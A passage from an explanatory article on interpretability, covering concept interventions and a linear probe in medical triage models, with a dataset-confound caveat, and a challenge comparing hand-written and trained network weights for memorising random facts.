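| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant. Raising the hazard concepts to levels that were high even among recognised cases corrected 19 missed cases and lost 24 recognised ones, almost the same effect as switching the concepts off. The interventions seem to have changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction.

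This result doesn't show that the concepts never matter. Basu and colleagues describe them as medical, but the concept library comes from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, and may have few concepts that fit this task well. They also scored free-text answers by searching for keywords, such as those for emergencies. Still, a user could not have corrected the model's errors here through its named concepts.

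Basu and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model without named concepts. Its answers caught only 65 of 144 urgent cases, or 45 per cent. Yet a linear probe of its internal vectors separated urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.982 where chance is 0.5. They conclude that the model's vectors contain information that it fails to use in its answers.

The makeup of the dataset may have helped the probe. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only the source of each text would score about 0.83. The probe's higher score of 0.982 still suggests that the vectors contain more information about urgency than the answers do, though probably by a smaller margin than that score implies.

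### Writing the weights by hand

A designer who chooses every weight, as in MadHatter, can guarantee both what the features mean and that the model relies on them, but the model performs worse. A public challenge from 2026 makes it possible to measure part of this drop in performance. Entrants write the weights of a small network that memorises facts, each of which pairs two input tokens with a label. The facts are random, so there are no attributes to exploit. Entrants may use any method except gradient descent or another general-purpose optimiser.

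The network adds a vector for the first token to a vector for the second, replaces negative numbers with zero, and computes a score for each label from the resulting neurons. In the organisers' own solution, each label has a set of neurons that must all be zero when that label is correct. For example, "her" might have neurons 1 and 2, "his" neurons 2 and 3, and "its" neurons 1 and 3. Each neuron subtracts its value from the score of every label whose set includes it. For a fact whose answer is "her", neurons 1 and 2 are zero. If neuron 3 has the value 1, the scores are 0 for "her" and −1 for the other two, so the network answers correctly.

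Labels are hard to separate because they have to share neurons. A different hand-written solution can store every possible fact if the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens. With fewer neurons, the silent sets overlap, and wrong labels sometimes reach zero along with the correct one.

When 90 per cent of the answers had to be right, trained networks could store about 9.7 times as many facts as the organisers' networks, and the number grew with size at nearly the same rate in both. When every answer had to be right, the gap was larger and widened as the networks grew, reaching a factor of about 27 in one comparison.

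The organisers also kept their hand-written input weights and trained only the output weights. These hybrid networks stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained ones at either level of accuracy. They did much better than networks with frozen random input weights, so the hand-written weights were useful, and training the output weights to fit them recovered much of the lost capacity.

The trained networks appear to store facts in patterns of active neurons rather than silent ones. Even a hand-written network that matched their capacity might therefore work differently.
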